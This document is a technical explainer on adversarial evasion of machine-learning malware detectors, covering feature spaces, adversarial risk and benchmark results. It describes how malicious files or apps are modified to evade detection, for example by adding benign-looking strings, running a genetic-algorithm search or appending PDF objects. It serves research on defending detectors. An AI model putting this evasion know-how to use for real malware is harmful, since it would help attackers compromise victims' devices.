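# Why malware classifiers fitted to a finite training set make more errors on adversarially modified samples

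## How a malware detector is fitted to its training samples

Malware is software that harms the person or organisation whose device runs it, for example by stealing data or encrypting files for ransom. Antivirus products recognise known malware by signatures, which are patterns that match files an analyst has already examined. New malware appears too fast for signatures alone. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, counted an average of 467,000 malicious files a day in 2024. Most products therefore also use machine learning. A learned malware detector, or malware classifier, learns a rule for telling malicious files from benign ones using a large set of labelled examples.

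Such detectors do well on files that researchers collect in the ordinary way. They do much worse on malicious files that someone has edited to get past them, even though the edited files still work. Security researchers call this evasion. The detectors discussed here use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a closed environment and records its behaviour, which takes longer and costs more.

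### From file to feature vector

Learning algorithms work on numbers, so the first step turns each file into a list of numbers, the feature vector $x$. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, write this step as a function $\Phi$ that maps a file $z$ in the problem space, the set of all real files, to a vector $x = \Phi(z)$ in feature space. The classifier's score depends only on $x$, so two files with the same vector get the same score even if they behave differently when opened.

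PDF documents are a simple example. A PDF is a hierarchy of linked objects, and keywords in the file identify each object's type. For an experiment on PDF malware in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) counted how often each keyword occurred. A document with one /OpenAction keyword and seven /Comment keywords has a 1 and a 7 in the corresponding positions of $x$. Each training set yielded about 100 keywords, and they capped every count at 100 so that a few unusual documents could not dominate. The text on the page and the code inside the objects affect $x$ only through the keywords that come with them.

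For Android apps the usual features record presence and not number. They come from Drebin, a detector that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, designed to run on a phone. Drebin collects strings from an app's compiled code and from its manifest, the file in which an app declares what it needs. The strings fall into eight sets:

- hardware the app requests
- permissions it requests
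- names of its components
- system messages it listens for
- calls to functions that Android restricts
- permissions it actually uses
- calls that often occur in malware
- network addresses

Drebin's data contained roughly 545,000 different strings, and $x$ has one coordinate for each, set to 1 if the app contains the string and 0 otherwise. An app that sends premium-rate text messages has 1s for the SEND_SMS permission, the telephony hardware and its other strings, but nearly all its coordinates are 0.

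*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that detectors built on features of this kind were still among the best in November 2026. Many now keep only about 10,000 of the strings. Training fixes the list, so a string that first appears later has no coordinate. In Hypercube, a collection of Google Play apps spanning four years, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occur in the training year.

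A neural network can classify Windows programs from their raw bytes, without a predefined list of features. Edward Raff and colleagues introduced the best-known detector of this type, MalConv, in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017). *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) describes its steps. MalConv reads up to the first two megabytes of a file and pads shorter files with a special symbol. It replaces each byte with eight numbers learned in training. Then it applies 128 learned filters to successive 500-byte windows and keeps only each filter's strongest response. A last layer turns those 128 responses into a score. Because each filter keeps only one response, at most 128 of the 4,195 windows in a file of the maximum size affect the score. More recent byte detectors use transformers, the type of network behind large language models.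 In *Bytes to Threats* (2026), Eljamal and Hendawi tested one of these, MalwareFormer, on the first 50,000 bytes of each program.

Much practical work uses features that fall between hand-picked strings and raw bytes. The *EMBER2024* benchmark (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains 3.2 million files in six formats. It describes each file with 2,568 numbers, including header fields, statistics on text strings, and a histogram of byte values.

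### The score and what training does to it

A detector uses a discriminant function $g$ to compute a single number from $x$, the score $g(x)$. It labels the file malware if $g(x) \ge 0$ and benign if $g(x) < 0$. Zero is the threshold, and the points where $g(x) = 0$ form the decision boundary. Some detectors compare the score with another value $t$, which is equivalent to comparing $g(x) - t$ with zero.

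Training starts from a set of $n$ labelled samples, $D = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)\}$, where $y_i = +1$ for malware and $y_i = -1$ for a benign file. The labels usually come from existing antivirus products. Arp and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least two of ten scanners flagged it. Joyce and colleagues rescanned each file at least 30 days after it first appeared. They labelled it malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it and benign if none did, and discarded the rest.

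In theory, the samples in $D$ are independent draws from an unknown distribution $p(x, y)$, which gives the probability of each combination of feature vector and label. This distribution represents the whole supply of files from which the samples were collected.

To measure how badly a score fits a label, one picks a loss function $\ell$. A common choice is the hinge loss, $\ell(y, g(x)) = \max(0,\, 1 - y\,g(x))$. For a malicious file the hinge loss is 0 if the score is 1 or more, 0.7 if the score is 0.3, and 2 if the score is −1. What one would like to make small is the risk, the expected loss on a new file drawn from $p$. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, point out, no one can compute the risk without knowing $p$. Training makes do with the empirical risk, the average loss over the samples at hand:

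$$\hat{R}_D(g) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, g(x_i)\big)$$

Minimising the empirical risk means adjusting the numbers inside $g$ to raise the scores of malicious training files and lower those of benign ones, until no further change reduces the average loss. When a change reduces the loss on one file but increases it on another, the fit favours the settings with the lower total loss. The empirical risk depends on $g$ only at the $n$ training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), call the difference between risk and empirical risk the generalisation gap. A detector with a small gap does about as well on new files from $p$ as on its training files.

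### Three kinds of score

A linear score multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$g(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per feature, and the constant $b$ shifts the total. Drebin's features are zeros and ones, so the score is the sum of the weights of the strings the app contains, plus $b$. In the FakeInstaller family, whose members send expensive text messages from repackaged versions of popular apps, the five strings with the largest weights had average weights of 1.12, 0.84, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.50. Three of the five concern sending SMS. An app with all five gets 3.55 from them, and its other strings can raise or lower the score.

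A kernel score compares the file with the training samples themselves:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, y_i\, k(x, x_i) + b$$

The kernel $k$ measures similarity, and the non-negative weights $\alpha_i$ are learned in training. Malicious samples that resemble $x$ raise the score, and benign ones that resemble it lower the score. A popular kernel is $k(x, x_i) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2)$, which equals 1 when the two vectors are identical and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger $\gamma$. Such scores usually come from a support vector machine (SVM), which minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. Drebin uses an SVM with a dot product as its kernel, which makes the score linear.

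A neural network builds its own intermediate features. With one hidden layer of $m$ units the score is

$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, \sigma(v_k \cdot x + b_k) + b, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Each unit computes a linear score and uses $\sigma$ to map it into the range from 0 to 1, and the last step takes a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Training sets all the weights together. Many networks, including the one in Biggio and colleagues' experiment, apply $\sigma$ again at the end so that the output lies between 0 and 1, like a probability. The threshold then changes from zero to one half, but every file keeps the same classification. MalConv and MalwareFormer have more layers and a different layout, but they also output a single score for malware.

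### Two kinds of error

A detector's false negative rate is the share of malicious files that it labels benign, and its false positive rate is the share of benign files that it labels malicious. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is one minus the false negative rate. Eljamal and Hendawi tested MalwareFormer on 17,211 malicious and 13,022 benign programs. It missed 245 malicious programs, a false negative rate of 1.42%, and flagged 253 benign ones, a false positive rate of 1.94%.

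Those figures come from a test set that was more than half malware. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that found about 80 benign files for every malicious one on a real network. If MalwareFormer's rates held there, then among 8,100 files it would catch about 99 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 155 of the 8,000 benign ones, so about three in five alarms would be false. A false positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the number of false alarms to eight.

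Raff and Nicholas (2020) note in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* that people stop using a detector that keeps blocking good software, at which point its accuracy no longer matters. Nguyen and colleagues set the maximum false positive rate for products in use at 0.1%, and prefer 0.001% or less. Arp and colleagues accepted 1% for Drebin, reasoning that the average American smartphone had only 41 apps installed in 2012.

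Lowering the threshold lets the detector catch more malware but also makes it flag more benign files. Whoever runs the detector can choose the balance. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious Python packages that ran at a false positive rate of 0.1% for the maintainers of the public package index and at 10% for a company's security team, which had few packages to check and more to lose from a miss. An untuned threshold can be badly misleading. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) reran Drebin's original settings with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 on apps newer than the training data. The detector missed about one in three malicious apps, and the choice of cut-off explained a significant share of the shortfall against a tuned version.

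A false negative rate therefore means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Researchers choose a low false positive rate, set each detector's threshold to meet it, and compare how much malware each one catches. At a false positive rate of 1%, Drebin detected 94% of malware in its original test, and the baseline classifier for EMBER2024, an ensemble of decision trees, detected 94.48%. These results come from different files and years, so comparing them does not show which method is better. *SEED* (2026) compares detectors this way at several false positive rates, because the detector that catches the most malware at 10% may not do so at a lower rate.

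Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies had set the detection threshold using the test files, but the files a detector will be used on are not available in advance. Choosing the threshold on separate validation files changed the estimated detection rates, in some cases by 35% or more in relative terms.

### The assumption behind ordinary testing

Researchers estimate how a detector will do on new files by holding some labelled files back from training and counting its errors on them. Arp and colleagues split their apps at random, trained on two thirds, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten such splits. If the held-back files and future files are both independent draws from the $p(x, y)$ that produced the training set, the error rates on a large test set will be close to the rates the detector will have in use.

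Software changes over time, so the assumption never holds exactly. This change is called temporal drift when it isn't aimed at the detector. EMBER2024 allows for some drift by training on 52 weeks of files and testing on the following 12, so the detection rate of 94.48% includes any errors that drift caused over those 12 weeks. The paper also reports two harder tests, which use the same 303,000 benign files. One adds 2,709 malicious files from families absent from the training set, and the other adds 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had at first missed. Both tests use the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every malicious file scores above every benign one. The result was 0.90 for the new families and 0.57 for the files that the antivirus products had missed. The second test had a higher proportion of malware, which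 by itself tends to raise this measure, so the difference in proportions does not explain the lower result.

Joyce and colleagues picked those 6,315 files because other products had missed them. An adversary can go further and target a particular detector. Demontis and colleagues note that learning algorithms assume training and test data follow the same distribution, an assumption that a well-crafted attack violates. Someone who edits a malicious file to lower $g(x)$ selects $x$ by its score. Such files can be common in use even where they are vanishingly rare under $p$, and a false negative rate measured on unmodified files does not show how many of them the detector will miss.

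## What counts as an error under adversarial perturbation

A false negative rate counts the malicious files that a detector misses as they stand. When an adversary can edit a file before the detector sees it, the count has to include every file that some permitted edit would get past the detector. Take a malicious file $z$, and let $A_k(z)$ be the set of versions of it that the adversary can produce within a perturbation budget $k$, for example by changing at most $k$ features. The original belongs to the set, because the adversary can always leave the file alone. If the detector labels any version in the set benign, the file counts as an error. The adversarial risk is the share of malicious files for which this happens:

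$$R_k(g) = \Pr\Big[\min_{z' \in A_k(z)} g(\Phi(z')) < 0 \;\Big|\; y = +1\Big]$$

The formula takes a minimum because one modified version that evades the detector is enough to count as an error. Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 0.8, and the strings that lower the score most have a weight of −0.3 each. Adding two of these strings lowers the score to 0.2, and adding three lowers it to −0.1. The app counts as an error at any budget of three or more, even though the detector classifies the original correctly.

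Biggio and colleagues describe the adversary's task in nearly the same way, as finding the lowest $g(x)$ within a maximum distance $d_{\max}$ of the original sample. Their adversary keeps lowering the score past zero because a defender could catch a file just below zero by shifting the threshold slightly. When the threshold is fixed at zero, any malware sample with a negative score counts as an error.

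How the adversarial risk compares with the ordinary false negative rate follows from the way the permitted sets nest:

$$A_0(z) = \{z\} \subseteq A_k(z) \subseteq A_{k+1}(z)$$

$$R_0(g) \le R_k(g) \le R_{k+1}(g)$$

Any modification the adversary can make with $k$ changes is also possible with $k+1$, and the minimum score over a larger set cannot be higher. The adversarial risk therefore never falls as the budget grows, and it is always at least $R_0$, the ordinary false negative rate. Some increase in errors is unsurprising, but its size needs explaining. The argument does not imply a large increase, and there is none for a monotone detector when the adversary can only add features, because added features never lower its score.

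Like the false negative rate, the adversarial risk has to be read together with the false positive rate, which researchers measure on unmodified benign files.

### Why the true label is clearer than for images

Much of the research on adversarial perturbation concerns images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that changes to an image usually have to be so small that a person still recognises the picture correctly. This limit keeps the original label correct. If enough pixels are altered, a photograph of a cat no longer shows a cat, and people can disagree about when that happens.

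A file is malware because of what it does when it runs. If an edited program still encrypts its victim's documents, it is still malware, however many bytes the edit added, and a detector that labels it benign is wrong. The perturbation budget therefore limits the attacker's effort and doesn't determine whether the label is correct. Biggio and colleagues recommend measuring changes with a distance that reflects this effort, such as the number of words a spammer alters in a message.

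Researchers must still check that an edited file remains harmful. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) therefore treat the original and modified files as equivalent if they give the same results on every test in an automated suite. A typical test feeds both programs the same input and compares their outputs. If an app crashes after editing, the detector has not made an error, however low a score it gives the app. Pierazzi and colleagues suspect that one earlier attack on Android detectors changed what some apps did, which might explain why many modified apps failed to work.

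A modified sample can still be malware even if it is not strictly equivalent to the original. For example, a program that has lost one of its functions but still steals passwords would fail some of the equivalence tests.

### From feature vectors back to working files

The adversarial risk depends on which modified files belong in $A_k(z)$. Pierazzi and colleagues identify four constraints that a study of real files should state in advance:

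- Available transformations are the kinds of edit the adversary can carry out automatically. Many studies allow only additive modifications, because removing code might break the malware.
- Preserved semantics is the behaviour that has to stay the same, as checked by the tests.
- Plausibility means that an analyst who inspects the file by hand would take it for a genuine one. Checking this usually takes human judgement.
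- Robustness to preprocessing means that the edit survives processing steps that involve no learning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

A change can preserve an app's behaviour but fail to survive preprocessing. Grosse and colleagues evaded an Android detector by adding entries to the app's manifest, which doesn't affect how the app behaves. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a preprocessing step could remove permissions the app never uses, which would undo the attack.

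Many experiments modify the vector $x$ directly instead of the files. The researcher looks for a change $\delta$ that makes $g(x + \delta)$ negative, subject to feature-space constraints that stand in for the constraints on real files. For Drebin's binary features, a common rule is that $\delta$ may turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. Biggio and colleagues give the corresponding rule for counts, which may only increase.

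Such rules cannot guarantee that a file with the vector $x + \delta$ exists, because the map $\Phi$ from files to vectors has no inverse. Some vectors correspond to no file. For example, no app's vector can mark a permission as used and every call that needs it as absent, since an app must contain such a call to use the permission. Other vectors correspond to many files. Herzog and colleagues worked with 33,280 code fragments from benign apps, but for detectors that keep 10,000 strings, only 3,143 of the fragments make distinct changes that the detector can register. The rest duplicate another fragment's effect or have none.

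An adversary who starts from a desired $\delta$ must therefore look for an edit to the file that comes close to it, and the edit usually changes other features too. In PDF documents, as Biggio and colleagues note, adding content can change several keyword counts together. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes side-effect features. With $\eta$ for the side effects, the modified file has the vector

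$$\Phi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

The adversary chose $\delta$ to lower the score, but $\eta$ is a side effect of the code and can raise or lower the score. An edit that looks sufficient from $\delta$ alone can therefore fail, or lower the score more than planned.

The nesting argument applies again here. If the feature-space attacker can use every vector that a real edit can produce, that attacker can reach a score at least as low as any real edit can. The adversarial risk in feature space is then an upper bound on the risk from working files. Herzog and colleagues call it a theoretical upper bound for this reason, and test their own detectors with additions taken from real code.

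A limit on the number of changed features can be too low to cover edits that an attacker could make. For example, transplanting one block of code may add 150 features, and an experiment that allows only 100 changes would exclude that edit. Pierazzi and colleagues consider such a limit less relevant for real files, and Herzog and colleagues instead limit the number of transplanted fragments to 100 per app.

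Pierazzi and colleagues met all four constraints and still evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin. Using a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, they generated working evasive apps in a few minutes each, on average. According to Herzog and colleagues, the method found an evasive version of every malicious app in all four configurations tested.

### Detection rate against budget

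Researchers usually report adversarial risk as a curve that plots detection rate against perturbation budget. The curve starts at the ordinary detection rate when the budget is zero, and in principle it can only fall as the budget grows.

The ELSA-RAMD benchmark measures how many malicious Android apps a detector catches when an attacker can change up to 0, 25, 50 or 100 features in each app. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports the results of the benchmark's 2025 competition. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, with nine benign apps for each malicious one. The test set had 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, described by up to 1,461,078 Drebin strings. A detector qualified only if it flagged at most 1% of the benign apps.

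The attacker knows the features and can request unlimited scores, but does not know the detector's weights. It searches with a genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of candidate changes, keeps the ones that lower the score most, recombines them and repeats. The first candidates come from features found in benign apps. The attacker can add some kinds of feature but not remove them.

Besides Drebin, the entrants included Sec-SVM, which spreads a linear detector's weight more evenly over its features, and SVM-CB, which limits the weights of features that are unstable over time. C-PCT is a neural network that learns from data arriving in sequence. DeepTrust, the winner, passes each app through neural networks in a fixed order until one meets a condition for deciding. The last column of the table comes from a separate track in which the attacker edited the apps themselves.

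| Detector | False positive rate | Detected, no changes | 25 features | 50 features | 100 features | Up to 100 edits to the app itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

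Drebin detected 966 of the 1,250 malicious apps in their original form. It detected six after 25 feature changes to each app, one after 50 changes, and none after 100. Twenty-five is fewer than one in 50,000 of the available features.

The ordinary detection rate poorly predicts the rest of the curve. Four of the five detectors start within three percentage points of each other, but their detection rates range from 0.5% to 43.3% at a budget of 25. The limit on false positives also affects the ranking. One of the networks inside DeepTrust, run alone, caught 47.0% at a budget of 25, more than the full system, but it did not qualify because it flagged 1.7% of benign apps.

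Every detector caught more malware when the attacker had to edit real apps than when it could change 100 entries in the feature vector, as expected if feature-space attacks give an upper bound on evasion. The two results are close for Drebin but far apart for DeepTrust, and the constraints on real files may not fully explain DeepTrust's gap. The attacker had to build a new app and run the entire detector on it to score each candidate, so a thorough search takes a lot of computation. A better search might have found more evasions.

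Any measured curve may understate the adversarial risk, because the risk is defined by the best modification that exists, and an experiment can count only the modifications that its attack finds. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, studied PAD-SMA, an Android detector designed to resist modification. In earlier tests, none of 15 attacks had succeeded on more than 16.55% of samples, even with no limit on the number of changed features. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed an attack specifically for binary features, which succeeded on 36.34% of samples with fewer than ten changes, on 89.79% with up to 50, and on 94.56% with no limit.

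Small technical choices, such as how an attack's changes are rounded, can greatly affect how often it succeeds. Attacks designed for continuous data such as images produce fractional changes, which must be rounded to zeros and ones before they can describe an app. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran one such attack on an ordinary neural network with different rounding methods. The attack succeeded on every sample with their own method and on 49.45% with the next best.

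A feature-space curve may overstate the risk from working files, because some of the successful vectors correspond to no working file, or understate it, because the attack missed modifications that would have succeeded.

### Noise, poisoned data and drift

Detectors also make errors that an adversary's edits did not cause. Ordinary test error is the false negative rate at a budget of zero. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such errors from their taxonomy because it covers only attacks.

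Robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to an adversary, because noise changes a file without regard to its score. Suppose an adversary can make 1,000 edits to a file and exactly one of them brings the score below zero. A randomly chosen edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of evading the detector, but the file still counts in full towards the adversarial risk because the adversary can search for the edit that works. In one experiment, adding random bytes to malicious programs produced no evasions.

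In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training samples, or tampers with the model itself, during training so that the detector learns a different $g$. In evasion, $g$ stays fixed and the attacker changes only the file that $g$ classifies. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to files they want the detector to miss. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. When the detector misses a modified file because of a planted pattern, the tampering during training is part of the cause.

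NIST is revising this terminology and opened a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Hamin and colleagues (2026), for comment on 9 November 2026. The draft still classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and lists evasion and data poisoning as separate keywords. It replaces the 2025 edition's "AI systems" with "SI systems". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

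Temporal drift changes the overall mix of files. Using the Hypercube collection, Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Although 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occur in the training year, the detectors lose a much smaller share of their information, because most of them keep only 10,000 strings. Those strings cover a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year and 27% in the test period. Many of the new strings probably belong to open-ended categories such as web addresses and component names, where each string occurs in few apps and would seldom be among the 10,000 anyway.

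An adversary needs strings that are on the list and that the detector associates with benign apps. All but one of the attackers that Herzog and colleagues simulated chose only code that added at least one string on the list. The exception had no knowledge of the features.

The Android benchmark can separate the effect of drift from that of adversarial perturbation. Its test apps are newer than its training apps, so the 22.7% of malware that Drebin missed with no features modified already includes any losses from drift. The tests with budgets of 25, 50 and 100 modified features use the same 1,250 malicious apps, so the further fall in the detection rate from 77.3% to zero comes from the modifications alone.

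A third track of the competition tested how well detectors coped with drift, the change in software over time, without an attacker. It covered four periods between 2020 and 2022 and summarised performance over time using the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Drebin came first with 0.793, ahead of DeepTrust with 0.782, although Drebin missed every malicious app at an attack budget of 100.

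### Malware that gets through by accident

Drift and evasion are harder to tell apart when malware developers change their code for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Suppose the developers of a password stealer replace its networking library with a faster one, and the new version happens to score below zero. They did not choose the change for its effect on the score, so it is not an adversarial perturbation, and the missed file is an ordinary false negative caused by drift. Vassilev and colleagues likewise reserve the term integrity violation, the category that includes evasion, for deliberate interference.

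The adversarial risk may nevertheless have already counted the old version as an error. If swapping the library was a permitted modification, $A_k(z)$ already contained a version that the detector would miss. The definition covers what permitted edits could achieve, whether or not anyone makes them and whatever their motive. Motive affects how often such a version appears, because changes made for reasons other than evasion sometimes raise the score and sometimes lower it, while an adversary keeps only the changes that lower it.

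Some malware authors fall in between. They may run new versions through several antivirus products and release the ones that pass, without having seen the detector in question. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attack developed against one model often works against another, so selecting files by other detectors' scores can also lower the score this detector gives them. The 6,315 malicious files in EMBER2024 that every product on VirusTotal had at first missed could include such files, but they could equally include programs that were merely new.

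Changes made with simple methods may still be deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation to find the changes.

When a classifier misses a malicious file in use, an analyst can seldom tell whether an adversarial change caused the error. The analyst would need the earlier version of the file and some knowledge of why its author changed it. In a controlled experiment, the researcher has both and can compare the file's scores before and after a change made to lower them.

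## Why training leaves the score undetermined where there are no samples

An evasive file needs a feature vector where the score is negative. In the Android benchmark, Drebin had such a vector within 25 changes of nearly every malicious app it had detected. Biggio and colleagues trace part of the problem to unsupported regions, the parts of feature space where the data distribution puts almost no probability. Their argument has five steps:

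1. Training minimises a loss averaged over the training samples.
2. Where $p(x)$ is close to zero, the value of $g$ has almost no effect even on the true risk, the expected loss on new files.
3. A finite training set has few or no samples there, so it provides even less evidence about what the score should be.
4. Fitting the detector therefore hardly constrains $g$ in those regions.
5. An adversary can modify a malicious file so that its vector falls in one of them.

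Regions without training samples make up nearly all of a typical feature space. In the PDF experiment, each training set had 500 files, described by about 100 keyword counts that could each range from 0 to 100. That allows more than $10^{200}$ different vectors. Many of them correspond to no real document, but an adversary needs only a few that do. The PDF format makes such documents easy to create because anyone can append new objects to an existing file, although removing objects tends to corrupt it.

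### What unlimited data would leave open

Step 2 does not depend on the size of the training set. Let $U$ be a region that contains a new file with probability $\varepsilon$, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be two scores that agree everywhere outside $U$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risks of the two detectors can differ only through files in $U$:

$$|R(g_1) - R(g_2)| \le \varepsilon$$

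If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a detector that mislabels every file in $U$ makes at most one more error per million files than a detector that labels them all correctly. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so it would also penalise a very wrong score in $U$. But the loss is nearly the same for a slightly negative score as for a slightly positive one, even though the sign of the score decides the label.

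When $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, the two risks are equal. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017), which tests a detector for malicious Flash files, applies this to the optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible error rate on $p$. It can label an empty region benign or malicious without changing its error rate. Even someone who knew $p$ exactly could not use the risk to choose between the two labels.

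The score also gives no warning that a file comes from such a region. For many detectors, as Biggio and colleagues point out, $g(x)$ amounts to an estimate of the probability that a file with vector $x$ belongs to a given class. By Bayes' rule the probability of malware is

$$p(y=+1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y=+1)\,p(y=+1)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose 1,000 of every million files have a certain vector, and 900 of those are malicious. Another vector occurs in only ten of every ten billion files, nine of them malicious. The probability of malware is 0.9 in both cases, so the score doesn't reflect that the first vector is a million times as common as the second.

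 Where $p(x)$ is zero, the formula divides zero by zero and the probability has no defined value, but the detector still returns a number.

### What a finite training set adds

Step 3 does depend on sample size. If the training files are independent draws, a region with a probability of one in a million has a 93% chance of containing none of the 75,000 apps in the Android benchmark's training set. With 3.2 million files, as in EMBER2024, that chance falls to 4%. More data can therefore supply evidence about regions where files are rare, but not about regions with zero probability, because no training set contains samples from them.

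A few samples in a rare region may still have little influence. Each has weight $1/n$ in the empirical risk, so the region's total weight stays near $\varepsilon$ however large $n$ becomes. A flexible detector can fit those samples without fitting others worse, but a simpler one may misclassify them if that reduces its errors on common files.

In step 4, the loss does not constrain the score away from the training files. The fitted weights still produce a score there because $g$ is a single formula, and the type of detector and the training algorithm determine what that score is.

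### Unsupported regions and other causes of error

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, list three conditions that can let an adversary evade a detector:

- Concept drift: the files the detector meets follow a different distribution from the one it learned.
- Modelling error: the true probability that a file is malicious is above the threshold, but the detector's estimate is below it.
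- Bayes error: benign and malicious files overlap in feature space, so even a perfect model makes some errors. The lowest achievable error rate is the Bayes error rate.

When the training set has too few samples from a rare region, the detector estimates that region's true probability of malware badly. This is modelling error, and Anderson and colleagues expect careful data collection and model selection to reduce it.

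Concept drift better describes what happens in an empty region. Under $p$, the region has no true probability for the detector to get wrong, and errors begin only when an adversary changes the distribution by sending files there. Concept drift in this sense is broader than temporal drift because it includes changes aimed at the detector.

Bayes error arises where benign files occur, so it doesn't depend on regions without samples. A high threshold for flagging malware makes it easier to exploit. For example, if three malicious files share a feature vector for every benign file that has it, the probability of malware given that vector is 0.75. A detector that requires a probability of at least 0.9 will let all of these files through.

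*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* gives a formula that separates overlap from the errors a different classifier could avoid. Let $E(f)$ be the error rate of a classifier $f$ on unmodified files, and $E_a(f)$ its error rate after an adversary has modified the malicious ones. Let $f^*$ be the classifier with the lowest $E$, and $f'$ the one with the lowest $E_a$. The attack raises the error rate of $f^*$ by the sum of two amounts:

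$$\text{feature vulnerability} = E_a(f') - E(f^*)$$

$$\text{learning vulnerability} = E_a(f^*) - E_a(f')$$

Suppose $f^*$ misclassifies 1% of files before the attack and 31% after it, while $f'$ misclassifies 6% of the modified files. Of the 30-point increase, 5 points are feature vulnerability, which no learning algorithm can remove without better features. The other 25 points are learning vulnerability.

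Those 25 points depend on how $f^*$ happens to label the empty regions. They don't come from fitting a finite sample, because $f^*$ is already the best classifier for the original distribution $p$. Two classifiers can both be optimal on $p$ and have very different error rates under attack.

In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) also separate error that shrinks with sample size from error that remains when the distribution is known. But they assume that data occur throughout the feature space, which excludes regions where data never occur.

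### A worked example with one keyword

Consider a detector with one feature, the number of times a certain keyword occurs in a PDF. Its training set has one malicious file with a count of 4 and one benign file with a count of 0. The score is

$$g(x) = e^{-0.25(x-4)^2} - e^{-0.25x^2} + b$$

The first term measures similarity to the malicious file, and the second measures similarity to the benign one. This kernel score is illustrative, with weights chosen by hand rather than by fitting a support vector machine. The table compares two values of $b$.

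| Keyword count | Score with $b=-0.1$ | Score with $b=+0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (benign training file) | −1.08 | −0.88 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 (malicious training file) | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 8 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| 20 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

Both versions classify the two training files correctly, with an average hinge loss of about 0.06 each. If an adversary raises the malicious file's count from 4 to 8, the version with $b=-0.1$ labels it benign, but the version with $b=+0.1$ still labels it malware.

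At a count of 8, the malicious file's term has fallen from 1 to 0.02 and the benign file's term is practically zero, so $b$ determines the label. The classifier labels the modified file benign because it no longer resembles the known malware, even though it resembles the benign file even less.

Setting $b$ to zero would lower the average loss to about 0.02, so the loss still depends somewhat on $b$ in this version. Doubling both kernel weights makes the hinge loss exactly zero for all three values of $b$, but the score at a count of 8 is still −0.06 with $b=-0.1$ and 0.14 with $b=+0.1$. A support vector machine would select among these solutions using its penalty on large weights, which is part of the algorithm and does not come from the two files.

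### Why rare regions matter to an adversary

A region containing one file in a million hardly matters for unmodified files. If there are 80 benign files for every malicious one, the region contains at most 0.0081% of malware, so mislabelling it raises the false negative rate by at most 0.0081 percentage points.

The adversarial risk can rise far more, because the adversary chooses where the modified file goes. If every malicious file can reach the region within budget $k$ and the detector labels the region benign, $R_k(g)$ is 100%. In the keyword example with $b=-0.1$, the adversarial risk for the malicious training file is zero with a budget of up to three added keywords and 100% with four or more. With $b=+0.1$, it is zero at every budget if the adversary can only add keywords.

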